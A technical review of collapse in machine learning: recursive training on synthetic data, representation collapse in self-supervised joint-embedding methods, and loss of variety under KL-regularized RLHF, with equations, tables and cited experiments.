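Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested this on language models with 9 to 125 million parameters, trained from scratch on short children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the stories, so even the "real" data came from models. Replacing the stories with each model's output raised the test error every time, and the error rose faster at a sampling temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. Adding the output to the existing data instead kept the error level or lowered it. But in an image generator trained on faces, the error rose slowly even when the data accumulated, and the model stopped producing details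 such as glasses.

Even when error stays bounded, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model can perform worse than one trained purely on real data. Accumulation can also fail at an earlier stage. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studies statistical pipelines that first choose which variables to keep, for example from thousands of gene measurements, and then fit a model. If recursively generated labels push a relevant variable too far down the ranking, the pipeline drops it, and no later fit can use it. A growing pool prevents this only if the relevant variables still rank highest in the pooled data, because more samples make the ranking more precise but cannot correct a wrong one.

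### How much real data is enough?

Bertrand and colleagues keep a fixed set of real examples, add r synthetic examples for each real one and fine-tune the previous model on the mixture. They prove that, with unlimited samples, the best achievable model is an attractor if

r(1 + Lε/c) < ½.

In this condition, ε is the distance between the best achievable model and the data, c is how sharply the model's fit worsens away from its optimum, and L is how sensitive that sharpness is to the data. If the model can represent the data perfectly, ε is zero and the condition requires r to be below one half, which means more than two-thirds of the examples must be real. The result holds only for models that start close enough to the optimum. With finite samples, the model stays near the optimum with high probability. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, and in the simpler discrete calculation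 any positive share of real data was enough.

In their image experiments, training also stayed stable with more synthetic data than the theorem allows. On CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs, a diffusion model stayed stable with as many synthetic images as real ones. On 70,000 photographs of faces, it was stable only with fewer than half as many synthetic images as real ones. In both cases, training on the mixtures slowly made the generated images less realistic but improved their coverage of the real data, so the degradation was not a loss of variety. Another type of generator showed the opposite trend on CIFAR-10.

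*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) finds that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving a model. In the paper's regression model, a share q of the data comes from a source with the wrong relation between inputs and labels. With plenty of data, the fit moves a fraction q of the way toward the wrong relation, which leaves a squared error of about q² times the squared difference between the two relations. Adding more data does not remove this error if q stays the same.

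At q = 0.01, that floor is 0.0001 times the disagreement. If the disagreement equals the label-noise variance, ordinary sampling error exceeds the floor until the training set has about 10,000 examples per parameter. The floor also depends on the synthetic source never improving. In the discrete loop with fresh data, the source does improve, because each generation's average distribution is closer to the human one than the last generation's was. Dohmatob and colleagues study one round of mixing, so their result does not contradict the stability theorem.

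Large-scale evidence suggests that the risk depends on the type of synthetic data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examines one round of training on mixtures of natural and synthetic text. Rephrased web text, mixed with natural text, made the loss fall considerably faster. Invented textbook-style passages often made performance worse, especially when the training budget was small. This setup is closer than the recursive experiments to how developers use synthetic data, but a single round cannot show whether errors compound.

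The disagreement over collapse is partly about the word. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error well above what the same amount of natural data would give. Ten batches of real data would reduce the regression error to about E/10, whereas the accumulating loop ends at 1.55E, about 15 times as much. Whether that loop has collapsed depends on the definition:

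| Work | What counts as collapse | Does the accumulating loop collapse? |
|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues | Rare content disappears, then the distribution stops resembling the original | Nothing disappears from the pool after the first batch |
| Seddik and colleagues | One outcome takes all the probability | No |
| Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Error grows without limit | No |
| Dohmatob and colleagues | Larger training sets stop reducing the error | Yes, the pool grows but the error does not fall |
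| *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* | Error is well above that from as much natural data | Yes |

In *Language Generation with Replay* (Racca, Valko and Sanyal, 2026), an adversary shows a generator valid sentences from an unknown language and may mix in the generator's own earlier output, including its mistakes. By this paper's standard, the generator succeeds if, from some point on, it produces only valid sentences that it has not yet seen. Success remains possible if the unknown language belongs to a list that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and every valid sentence eventually appears. For some larger collections of languages, replaying the generator's output makes an otherwise possible task impossible. A successful generator might still ignore most of the language, because the standard requires only validity and novelty.

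### What happens to language

The best-known experiment combined drift with sharpening. Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. The fine-tuned model then continued every passage in the training set, and its continuations became the next training set. When later training sets contained none of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. When each generation kept a random 10 per cent of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

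The continuations came from beam search rather than random sampling. Beam search looks for a highly probable continuation by keeping several candidates at each step, here five. Later generations lost variety and accumulated errors at the same time. They mostly wrote text to which the first model assigned higher probability, as expected from sharpening, but they also wrote some passages that the first model would almost never have produced. By the ninth generation, a prompt about church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

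In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) studied which features of language disappear. Liu put five models of 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters through ten rounds of training, each on 3,000 of its own texts, with no human data. In GPT-2, question marks fell by 92 per cent and passive verbs by 56 per cent, while connectives such as "however" and "moreover" rose by 126 per cent. Vocabulary variety rose by 10 per cent and sentence structure appeared to become more complex, so the text would have seemed richer by the usual summary statistics.

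Liu found that the number of nested grammatical relations a feature requires predicted its decline better than its frequency did, whereas simple drift would remove the rarest features first. The rank correlations across the five models were 0.54 for grammatical depth and 0.23 for frequency. In a control model trained on human text, the correlation with grammatical depth was only 0.04. The pattern was not statistically significant in GPT-2 alone, and exclamation marks fell by 99 per cent even though they require no grammar. Liu's default sampling cut off improbable tokens and penalized repetition, but the pattern held under other sampling rules.

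Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, compare recursive training with how languages change as each generation of speakers learns from the last. In a standard model of that process, a chain of learners who follow Bayes' rule converges to their shared prior, the expectations they hold before seeing any data. Unlike in pure resampling, the prior pulls every generation in the same direction, much as fresh data would, so the chain ends in a degenerate state only if the prior is narrow.

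In one experiment, LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B generated 50,000 passages in each of ten generations. In each generation, the original base model was fine-tuned on the latest passages, so it served as the shared prior. Compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures, rose to 0.47 by the third generation and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. When the experiment started from artificially regular text, compositionality rose only slightly, from 0.52 to 0.54, and then fell to 0.33.

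Keeping the 70 per cent of passages that a larger model judged best at conveying information sustained compositionality, but keeping a random 70 per cent did not. The larger model brings in information from outside the loop, so the result is weak evidence about models that filter their own output. Filtering is common in practice, which makes this experiment more realistic than Liu's closed loop, but neither experiment adds new human text, which a web-scale training set would contain.

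### Diffusion models and blur

Diffusion models, which generate most synthetic images, start from random noise and remove it step by step. They stop slightly before the end because the last steps are numerically unstable, so each image retains a little noise. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) shows that this leftover noise alone causes recursive training to drift, even with unlimited data and perfect learning.

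If every training set contains a share α of fresh data, the model converges to

α Σ (1 − α)^k B_{k+1}(p*),

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and B_k(p*) is the real distribution after k rounds of blurring. A fraction α of the final distribution has gone through one round, α(1 − α) through two, and so on. Fine detail suffers most. With 10 per cent fresh data and a stopping time of 0.1 in their units, the limit preserves 66 per cent of a simple feature such as an off-centre average but only 13 per cent of tenth-order detail. If the data form two separate peaks, the most heavily blurred copies merge them into one.

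As α approaches zero, the limit becomes pure Gaussian noise. The model has then lost all information about the data, but its outputs still vary, so this kind of collapse is not degenerate. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) also found, in a simulation over 20 generations, that the distribution spread out with 10 per cent fresh data but remained stable with 90 per cent.

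Khelifa and colleagues prove that bringing the stopping time closer to zero in every generation eliminates the accumulated blur if learning is otherwise perfect. With realistic errors, the model stays within a limited distance of the predicted distribution. They checked the theory on simple mixtures and CIFAR-10. Modern samplers already correct some of the leftover noise, so commercial image generators may blur less than the formula predicts.

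### When the random numbers repeat

All the drift calculations assume that samples are independent. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Break Step* that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can break this assumption. Users often set a seed, a number that makes random draws reproducible. When a user sets one seed for a whole batch of prompts, vLLM uses the same draws for each prompt.

The program draws a random number x for every possible token and chooses the token with the highest ratio of probability to x. A token with probability 0.1 is chosen 91 per cent of the time if its x is 0.01, and almost never if its x is 1. Over many independent draws, it is chosen 10 per cent of the time. But if thousands of prompts share the same draws, the same tokens with small x appear at the same positions in unrelated texts. Training makes those tokens more probable, and if the next generation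 uses the same seed, their ratios will be even higher.

Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation. They measured variety by the share of four-word sequences that were unique, which started at 0.98 or above in every run. After three generations, the share had fallen to 0.15 with a single seed throughout, compared with 0.95 when the seed changed each generation and above 0.99 when each prompt had its own seed. In seven models from five families, repeating the seed reduced the share to between 0.05 and 0.38, while separate seeds kept it at 0.98 or higher.

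Liu and Han corrected the faulty sampling by switching to separate seeds, but a phrase that had come to fill every text still appeared at the start of 46 per cent of texts. Even with separate seeds, three of eight models became incoherent, although their four-word sequences stayed varied.

Sharing one random seed across prompts does not explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who used beam search. But Liu and Han found signs of this fault in the published data of a peer-reviewed study that fine-tuned Gemma-2-27B. In one round of that study, three-quarters of the released texts repeated nearly as often as a batch with a shared seed would. Some reports of rapid collapse may therefore reflect how researchers configured the sampler. Rerunning those experiments with a separate seed for each prompt would show how much of the collapse remains.

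## Networks that learn to predict their own representations

A self-referential loop can also leave the data unchanged, with the network supplying only the training target. In joint-embedding training, a common way to learn from unlabelled images, a program makes two altered copies of a photograph, called views, by randomly cropping, recolouring or blurring it. An encoder turns each view into a representation, and the network learns to predict one view's representation from the other's. This is easy if the representations record the object and not the crop, but it is also easy if the encoder gives every photograph the same representation, which is called complete representation collapse.

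*Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of this kind called BYOL. One network encodes the first view, and a small extra network, the predictor, is trained to predict the target from the result. The target comes from a slow copy of the encoder, whose weights initially move 0.4 per cent of the way toward the current encoder's weights after each update. The idea came from an experiment in which Grill and colleagues measured how accurately a simple linear classifier could sort ImageNet photographs using a network's representations. An untrained network scored 1.4 per cent, but a second network trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8 per cent. BYOL repeats this improvement continuously and reached 74.3 per cent.

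*Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning* (Chen and He, 2020) introduced SimSiam, which drops the slow copy and uses the current encoder for both views. Its loss is the negative cosine of the angle between prediction and target, so its minimum is −1. An encoder with a constant output reaches that minimum, and neither method's loss contains a term that penalizes constant outputs.

Both methods usually avoid collapse, and Chen and He found which parts matter by removing them. SimSiam has a stop-gradient, so each update treats the target as a constant. Without it, the loss dropped almost immediately to −1, the outputs stopped varying, and accuracy fell from 67.7 to 0.1 per cent, the level of guessing. Removing the predictor also reduced accuracy to 0.1 per cent. Freezing the predictor at random weights gave 1.5 per cent, but the loss stayed high, so the network had failed to train rather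 than collapsed.

BYOL can work without the slow copy if its predictor learns faster. Without the copy, it scored 0.3 per cent at the predictor's usual learning rate and 66.9 per cent at ten times that rate.

### One mode of a linear network

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained these results with linear networks. Under simplifying assumptions, training splits into independent modes, each with its own small set of equations. In one mode, the encoder multiplies its input by w, the predictor multiplies the result by p, and the target network multiplies its input by τw. The factor τ is below 1 while a slow copy lags behind a growing encoder, and it is always 1 in SimSiam. The input has variance 1, and each view adds noise of variance σ² (unrelated to the branching parameter). Weight decay, a routine penalty that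 shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, acts at rate η. If the encoder and predictor learn equally fast, the weights follow

dw/dt = w[p(τ − (1 + σ²)p) − η]

dp/dt = w²[τ − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp.

When p is below τ/(1 + σ²), the predictions are too small on average. The encoder increases w to enlarge them, but this enlarges the next target too, so w keeps growing while p catches up. The stop-gradient is essential because it prevents the encoder from reducing the error by shrinking the target. Without it, and with τ = 1, the first equation becomes

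dw/dt = −w[(p − 1)² + σ²(1 + p²) + η].

The bracket is positive for every p, so w decays to zero. Removing the predictor amounts to fixing p at 1. Even with the stop-gradient, w then shrinks at a rate of σ² + η, because the unscaled prediction contains too much noise.

The linear model counts against Grill and colleagues' suggestion that BYOL avoids collapse because its predictor stays close to optimal. When p has its optimal value, τ/(1 + σ²), the encoder receives no push to grow, and weight decay slowly shrinks it. When Tian and colleagues computed the optimal predictor directly during training, accuracy on STL-10, a set of small photographs, was only 32 to 41 per cent, compared with 74 to 75 per cent for an ordinary linear predictor. They had more success setting p close to |w|, a relation that weight decay produces by itself in the linear model. On ImageNet this gave 72.4 per cent, compared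 with 69.9 per cent for a linear predictor trained in the usual way.

### The fold

Weight decay gradually erases any initial difference between w² and p². Once they are equal, a single equation remains:

dp/dt = p²[τ − (1 + σ²)p] − ηp.

With τ = 1, σ² = 1 and η = 0.08, the right-hand side factors into −2p(p − 0.1)(p − 0.4). The equilibrium at 0 is the collapsed state and the one at 0.4 is informative. Both are attractors, and the unstable equilibrium at 0.1 separates their basins. A mode that starts at 0.09 therefore collapses, while one that starts at 0.11 grows to 0.4. Stronger weight decay brings the two nonzero equilibria together:

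| Weight decay η | Edge of the collapsed basin | Informative equilibrium | Rate of return to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Above 0.125 | None | None | – |

In general, the two equilibria meet in a fold at η = τ²/(4(1 + σ²)), and above that value only the collapsed equilibrium remains. The informative equilibrium is still at 0.25 when it vanishes, and the mode then falls to 0. In a continuous transition, the equilibrium would have shrunk to 0 first. The rate of recovery from small disturbances drops to zero at the fold, so the Lyapunov exponent of training is zero there even though the transition is discontinuous. Some models of self-rewarded training have a similar fold.

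BYOL works better with a small amount of weight decay than with none, scoring 74.5 per cent on STL-10 compared with about 71 per cent. Tian and colleagues attribute the benefit to weight decay tying the encoder to the predictor, so that the encoder has to learn whatever the predictor learns.

Without weight decay, the boundary also differs in that the final encoder weight shrinks smoothly to zero there. The difference w² − p² stays fixed during training, so a mode that starts with a tiny w and a predictor weight p₀ ends at w² = ¼ − p₀² (again with τ = σ² = 1). The final w² is 0.09 for p₀ = 0.4 and 0.01 for p₀ = 0.49, and for p₀ above 0.5 the encoder learns nothing. However, this boundary separates starting points under fixed settings, so it is not a phase transition in the sense of a system that changes as a parameter varies.

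*Drive vs. Decay* (De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same kind of boundary for joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which usually predict the representation of a hidden part of the input from that of a visible part. For each mode, the paper computes a ratio μ, the force that makes the encoder grow divided by the force that makes it shrink. Without weight decay, a mode escapes collapse if μ exceeds 1, which in the one-mode example means p < 0.5, as calculated above. With weight decay, the condition in the same example is 0.1 < p < 0.4 at η = 0.08, the same limits as the two equilibria in the table. Neither condition includes the speed of the slow copy, which determines how fast a mode escapes or collapses but not which of the two happens. This is consistent with SimSiam's success without a slow copy.

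The theory was tested on more than 800 small models trained on tables of data. When most of the input was visible, raising the predictor's initial weights from the low to the high range cut normalized accuracy from 0.87 to 0.59, as the theory predicts. The exact threshold carries over less well to transformers. In one group of runs, the upper quartile of μ was only 0.55 at the start, yet the representations gained dimensions during training.

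### How normalization removes the trap

The linear model predicts that strong weight decay makes collapse unavoidable, but SimSiam avoided it when Bao (2023), in *Feature Normalization Prevents Collapse of Non-contrastive Learning Dynamics*, trained it on CIFAR-10 with weight decay far above the default. Its accuracy stayed above the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The cosine loss accounts for this because it depends only on the direction of a representation. As the weights shrink, the same small change in a weight turns the representation further, so the gradient grows, while weight decay weakens in proportion to the weights. In Bao's equation, halving the overall size of both the encoder and the encoder–predictor product makes the main growth term four times as strong.

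A network can therefore start with collapse as its only attractor and leave that regime as its weights shrink. In Bao's simulation, a fold in reverse created a stable informative equilibrium after 2,200 epochs (passes through the data). This process provides the kind of negative feedback that self-tuning requires, but it moves the network away from the fold instead of holding it there.

Experiments on removing normalization have produced conflicting results. Bao reports that BYOL and SimSiam collapse immediately when trained on plain squared error, but Grill and colleagues found that BYOL without normalization performed reasonably close to the standard version.

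### Losing some dimensions

A real network has many modes, and some can collapse while others grow. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (Jing, Vincent and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes complete collapse, in which all representations shrink to one point, from dimensional collapse, in which they still vary but along fewer directions than the network provides. A common measure of how many directions are in use is the effective rank, which is e raised to the entropy of the directions' strengths. This is the same formula as for the effective number of answers, with strengths in place of probabilities. Two equally strong directions give an effective rank of 2.

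In the linear theory of De Melo Costa and colleagues, the number of modes with μ above 1 limits how many dimensions can grow. A count based on this limit predicted the effective rank after training, with a correlation of 0.91 on two of their tabular datasets and 0.62 on the third. Training loss was a poor guide to rank and accuracy, because a low loss can mean that the representations contain little left to predict. In one comparison, standard models had an average loss of 0.000, an effective rank of 4.2 and an accuracy of 28 per cent, while models with a redesigned predictor had a loss of 0.457, a rank of 12.5 and an accuracy of 43 per cent.

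The redesigned predictor starts close to the identity function, so at first it barely changes its input. In short ImageNet runs it raised the effective rank from 107 to 189 and accuracy from 25.2 to 31.7 per cent, although longer training narrowed the gap. Freezing this predictor at its starting point made the representation collapse, as fixing p at 1 does in the one-mode model.

Dimensional collapse also affects contrastive methods. These methods pull the representations of two views of the same photograph together and push those of different photographs apart, so a constant output no longer minimizes the loss. Jing and colleagues trained SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, on ImageNet and found that its 128-dimensional outputs did not vary along some directions.

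Collapse can arise in two ways. In a one-layer linear network, the weights along a direction grow if different photographs vary more along it than two views of the same photograph do, and otherwise decay to zero. Strong random recolouring can therefore erase colour from the representation. In networks with more than one layer, a direction's growth rate also depends on its strength in the other layers. If a direction has strength s in each of two layers, s grows at a rate proportional to s³. Relative to its strength, a direction at 0.5 therefore grows 25 times as fast as one at 0.1, so weak directions fall far behind without ever shrinking.

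### Collapse without a self-made target

Some other failures with similar names do not require a network to learn from its own output. Neural collapse, for example, occurs in classifiers trained on human labels. Late in training, the representations of all images in a category converge on one point, while the points for different categories spread evenly apart. With ten categories, the representations occupy only nine dimensions, yet the classifier may label every training image correctly. Weight decay also has a different effect here. *Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) reports that either too little or too much of it prevents neural collapse.

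Rank collapse in attention layers occurs as representations pass from layer to layer, and it can occur without any training. Attention replaces each token's representation with a weighted average over the tokens in the text. De Melo Costa and colleagues note that the weights are typically almost uniform in an untrained network. If they were exactly uniform, a single layer would give every token in the text the same representation, unless a shortcut preserved the originals.

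Loss of plasticity is a decline in a network's ability to learn new tasks, as happened in the network trained on 2,000 human-labelled tasks in succession. A network can lose plasticity while its representations still separate the categories it has already learned.

### Making a constant output costly

BYOL and SimSiam have to stay out of the collapsed basin. Other methods, like contrastive ones, change the loss so that the basin shrinks or disappears. VICReg, which *VICReg* (2021) introduced, combines the usual matching term with two penalties. *Radial-VCReg* (2026) gives the variance penalty for each dimension as

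max(0, 1 − √(variance + ε)),

where ε is a small constant, 0.0001 in the original code. A perfectly constant output remains an equilibrium because the slope of the penalty is zero there. But the slope is already 0.1 at a standard deviation of 0.001 and almost 1 at 0.1, so small differences between images tend to grow. In the linear theory of De Melo Costa and colleagues, this allows some modes with μ below 1 to escape.

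The variance penalty alone would allow dimensional collapse, because a network could copy one varying number into all its dimensions. The covariance penalty adds up the squared covariances between dimensions and divides by the number of dimensions. This penalty is 127 for 128 identical dimensions of variance 1, and it is zero only when the dimensions are uncorrelated.

DINO, the method of *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), avoids two opposite kinds of collapse by balancing centering against sharpening. Its network outputs a probability distribution over K arbitrary categories and learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. Centering subtracts a running average from the copy's outputs, which stops one category from dominating but pushes the distribution toward uniformity. Sharpening lowers the copy's temperature, which has the opposite effect.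 The entropy of the target went to 0 without centering and to its maximum, ln K, without sharpening. In both cases the output no longer depended on the image, so high entropy in a single output does not rule out collapse.

*The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) found that DINO's average output vector grew rapidly without centering, while classification got worse. According to *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?* (2022), SimSiam's predictor and stop-gradient have a similar effect to centering, because together they counteract the part of the representation that all images share.

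### A Gaussian target and its blind spot

In *LeJEPA*, Balestriero and LeCun (2025) constrain the whole distribution of representations, not only its variances and covariances. They prove that an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same spread in every direction, minimizes the worst-case error over possible later tasks. Their penalty, SIGReg, projects a batch of representations onto random directions and measures how far each projection departs from a standard bell curve.

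This test heavily penalises a constant output. In a batch of 256, representations that all lie at the origin receive a penalty about 100 times as large as Gaussian samples do. LeJEPA therefore does not need the stop-gradient, the slow copy or the predictor. It trained successfully with about 50 network designs on a ten-category subset of ImageNet, and a large model reached 79 per cent accuracy on the full set.

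Partial collapse is harder to detect. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, searched for batches of 256 representations that would pass the SIGReg test while occupying only some of their 64 dimensions. All the batches they found occupying 48 dimensions passed, as did 90 per cent of those occupying 32.

Sampling noise makes missing dimensions hard to detect in a batch of 256. If 16 of the 64 dimensions are missing, the true variance differs between random directions, and these differences have a variance of about 0.010. Sampling alone produces a variance of 0.008 in the variances measured from 256 samples, even for a perfect Gaussian. Testing more directions does not help, but a batch of 1,024 reduces the noise to 0.002 and exposes the missing dimensions. These batches were deliberately constructed, but Das and Chaudhari also found that the effective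 dimensionality of actual LeJEPA representations stayed well below the maximum throughout training.

They argue that a perfect Gaussian would be the wrong goal anyway, because it is optimal only for the worst possible task. In a Gaussian, the length of a representation is independent of its direction, whereas the matching term pushes ambiguous images toward shorter representations. A penalty that fixed the distributions of length and direction without requiring them to be independent scored 81.0 per cent on a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Also requiring independence lowered the score to 80.0 per cent, and SIGReg scored 78.9 per cent. A network that uses its dimensions unequally is therefore not necessarily damaged.

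### Video and text

JEPAs can also serve as world models, which predict the representation of the next video frame, often from the current frame and an action. *LeWorldModel* (2026) describes existing JEPA world models as highly prone to collapse. It trains a 15-million-parameter model directly from pixels with only a prediction loss and SIGReg, and reports competitive results on control tasks. *No Gaussian Required* (2026) uses the actions to prevent collapse. Its model must learn to infer the action from two successive representations, which is impossible if the representations are constant.

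A representation can vary widely and still omit important information. For example, an encoder that records only the background of each video gives different outputs for different videos, but its next output is trivial to predict because the background stays still. *MotionJEPA* (2026) examines such failures in games with slow or static features. It tuned the settings of each competing method and attributes the collapse to the remedies themselves rather than to poor tuning. *AVL-JEPA* (2026) similarly argues that most methods protect global statistics such as variance and rank, so they can still lose information about causes and effects while keeping the rest.

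Text poses a further problem because one context often permits several different words. Suppose two continuations are equally likely and the encoder represents them as +1 and −1. The best single prediction is 0, with an average squared error of 1. Moving the two representations to +0.1 and −0.1 cuts the error to 0.01 without improving the prediction. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) argues that a model which makes one prediction per context must either have a large error or lose the distinction between valid words. The paper contrasts this with images, where the surroundings of a hidden patch usually leave fewer possibilities.

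## Loss of variety after reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can push most of a language model's probability onto one or two of many valid continuations, which researchers call mode collapse. Robert Kirk and colleagues documented this in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Their models gave less varied answers after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

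RLHF trains a policy on its own samples, but a single round with a KL penalty has a fixed end point, which we can calculate. The loss of variety therefore need not come from a runaway loop.

### Where one round of training ends

Under a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy is the reference distribution tilted toward answers with a higher reward r, with Z rescaling the results to sum to one:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z.

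Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Writing out the KL divergence of any policy π from π* and rearranging the terms gives

expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Training maximizes the left side. Only the last term on the right depends on π. It is zero when π equals π* and lowers the total otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

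Z cancels when we compare two answers. The odds between them under π* are the reference odds times e^(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. Two answers with equal rewards therefore keep their reference ratio at any β. When β is small, even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. If two answers start at 50 per cent each and one earns 0.1 more, β = 0.02 multiplies its odds by e^5, or about 148, and the split becomes 99.3 to 0.7. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes β = 0.001 as common, and at that value the factor exceeds 10^43.

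The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. β also determines whether the trained model favors a better answer over one that was more likely under the reference model. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, an answer with a reward of 0.75 is 6.7 times as probable under the reference model as an answer with a reward of 1. The better answer becomes the more probable one only when β falls below 0.13.

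The optimal policy π* depends only on the rewards, β and the reference model. If the model can represent any distribution, π* is an attractor, because the objective has a single peak and small uphill updates bring a disturbed policy back to it. When the reward gaps are large compared with β, π* is nearly degenerate. As β falls, π* concentrates smoothly, with no threshold at which its variety suddenly disappears.

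### Does the KL penalty prevent collapse?

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the policy cannot collapse to a single answer if the reference model gives every answer some probability, because π* then does too. The proof is correct, but it allows probabilities as small as 10^−43. GX-Chen and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. When β is small, or when the rewards are equal but the reference strongly favours one answer, the optimum itself has little variety, so even perfect training would end in mode collapse.

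In a test of equal rewards, Qwen2.5-3B was trained to produce either 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either number. Across a range of values of β, all but one of the standard runs ended up producing a single number. In most runs it was 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula accounts for a preference for 1, but not for the complete loss of 2 unless the reference was already extremely lopsided. It cannot account for any run that ended on 2. The training process must therefore have contributed to the loss of variety.

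Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider gradient training on the expected reward alone. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of answers i and j then changes at the rate

p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where a is an answer's advantage, its reward minus the policy's current average. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, the more common of two equally good answers gets the larger push. Sinha and colleagues call this a rich-get-richer loop and argue that it makes collapse inevitable.

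For example, suppose a policy gives two good answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bad answer 0.5, with rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The first good answer starts with 60 per cent of the good responses. Solving the equations shows that its share rises to 83 per cent by the time the policy is right 99 per cent of the time, and to 93 per cent when it is right 99.9 per cent of the time. The ratio between the two good answers grows more slowly than the exponential rate Sinha and colleagues suggest, because the advantage of a good answer shrinks as the bad one disappears. However, nothing in the expected reward reverses the drift toward the first answer.

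With a KL penalty, if an answer's probability rises above its level in π*, the penalty outweighs the reward and pushes the probability back down. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes collapse but object that it needs careful tuning. They prefer to divide each reward by the answer's frequency among the current samples, so that rare good answers receive a larger reward. In their test on a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, GRPO, a widely used algorithm that scores each sample against others from the same prompt, converged on one region even with an entropy bonus. GRPO with the divided rewards found all four.

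The penalty can also stop working once the variety is gone. Suppose developers subtract it from the reward and, as in GRPO, compare each sample with the others in its group. If every sample is the same answer, all receive the same score and the policy does not change. The collapsed state is then absorbing in practice, even though π* gives the missing answers a positive probability.

Dymetman identifies a cause of collapse that would remain even with perfect optimization. When rewards are 0 or 1 and the model can represent any distribution, lowering β brings the optimum closer to the "filtered model", which is the reference with the wrong answers removed and the relative proportions of the right ones unchanged. Real models cannot represent every distribution. If a model cannot represent the filtered model, a small β favours whichever policy it can represent that is right most often. This may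 be a policy that has memorized one right answer, since such a policy is easy to represent.

His example uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence earns the reward if its first and last tokens match. The policy chooses the last token from the middle one alone, so it cannot check for a match directly. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97 per cent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97 per cent on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about half its probability to the other six sequences that earn the reward, such as 010. The policy of the same type that best covered the filtered model was more varied, but it earned the reward only 39 per cent of the time.

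Dymetman also removed the restriction, so that the model could represent the filtered model. Training from the reference at a small β still led to collapse. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. The optimum was the same either way, so this collapse depended on the path training took.

### The direction of the penalty

In work on rewards for correct answers, *Beyond Mode Collapse* and Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) both trace lost variety to the direction of the KL penalty. KL divergence is not symmetric. The standard penalty, the "reverse" direction KL(π ‖ π_ref), is large when the policy often writes answers that the reference rarely would, but small when the policy merely drops some of the reference's answers. The forward direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), is large when the policy drops answers.

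GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this intuition comes from models too simple to fit their target. They show that the optimum under a forward penalty is βπ_ref/(Λ − r), with the constant Λ chosen so that the probabilities sum to one, and that it can also concentrate on one answer. For two answers with equal reference probabilities and a reward gap of 0.1, the two formulas leave the lower-scoring answer with these shares:

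| β | Reverse penalty | Forward penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 0.1 | 26.9% | 29.3% |
| 0.02 | 0.7% | 9.0% |
| 0.001 | Less than 10⁻⁴¹% | 0.5% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the forward penalty does not guarantee variety. At small β, however, only the forward penalty keeps the lower-scoring answer common enough to appear in samples.

Experiments with correctness rewards suggest that the standard penalty is hard to tune. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) continued training a mathematics model from its best checkpoint, which also served as the reference. With a penalty weight β of up to 0.1, the penalty only delayed a decline in test accuracy. With β = 1, it prevented the decline but also stopped the model from improving. Raising β reduced the reverse divergence much faster than the forward divergence, as expected if the model was dropping some of the reference's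 answers.

Training software may not apply the penalty as the formula defines it. Computing the exact divergence over all possible texts is impractical, so programs estimate it from samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, show that the version in common GRPO implementations gives a biased gradient and so does not optimize the intended objective. Another version adds the log-ratio of the two models' probabilities directly to the loss. The average gradient of this term is zero, so it has no systematic effect on the policy at any value of β.

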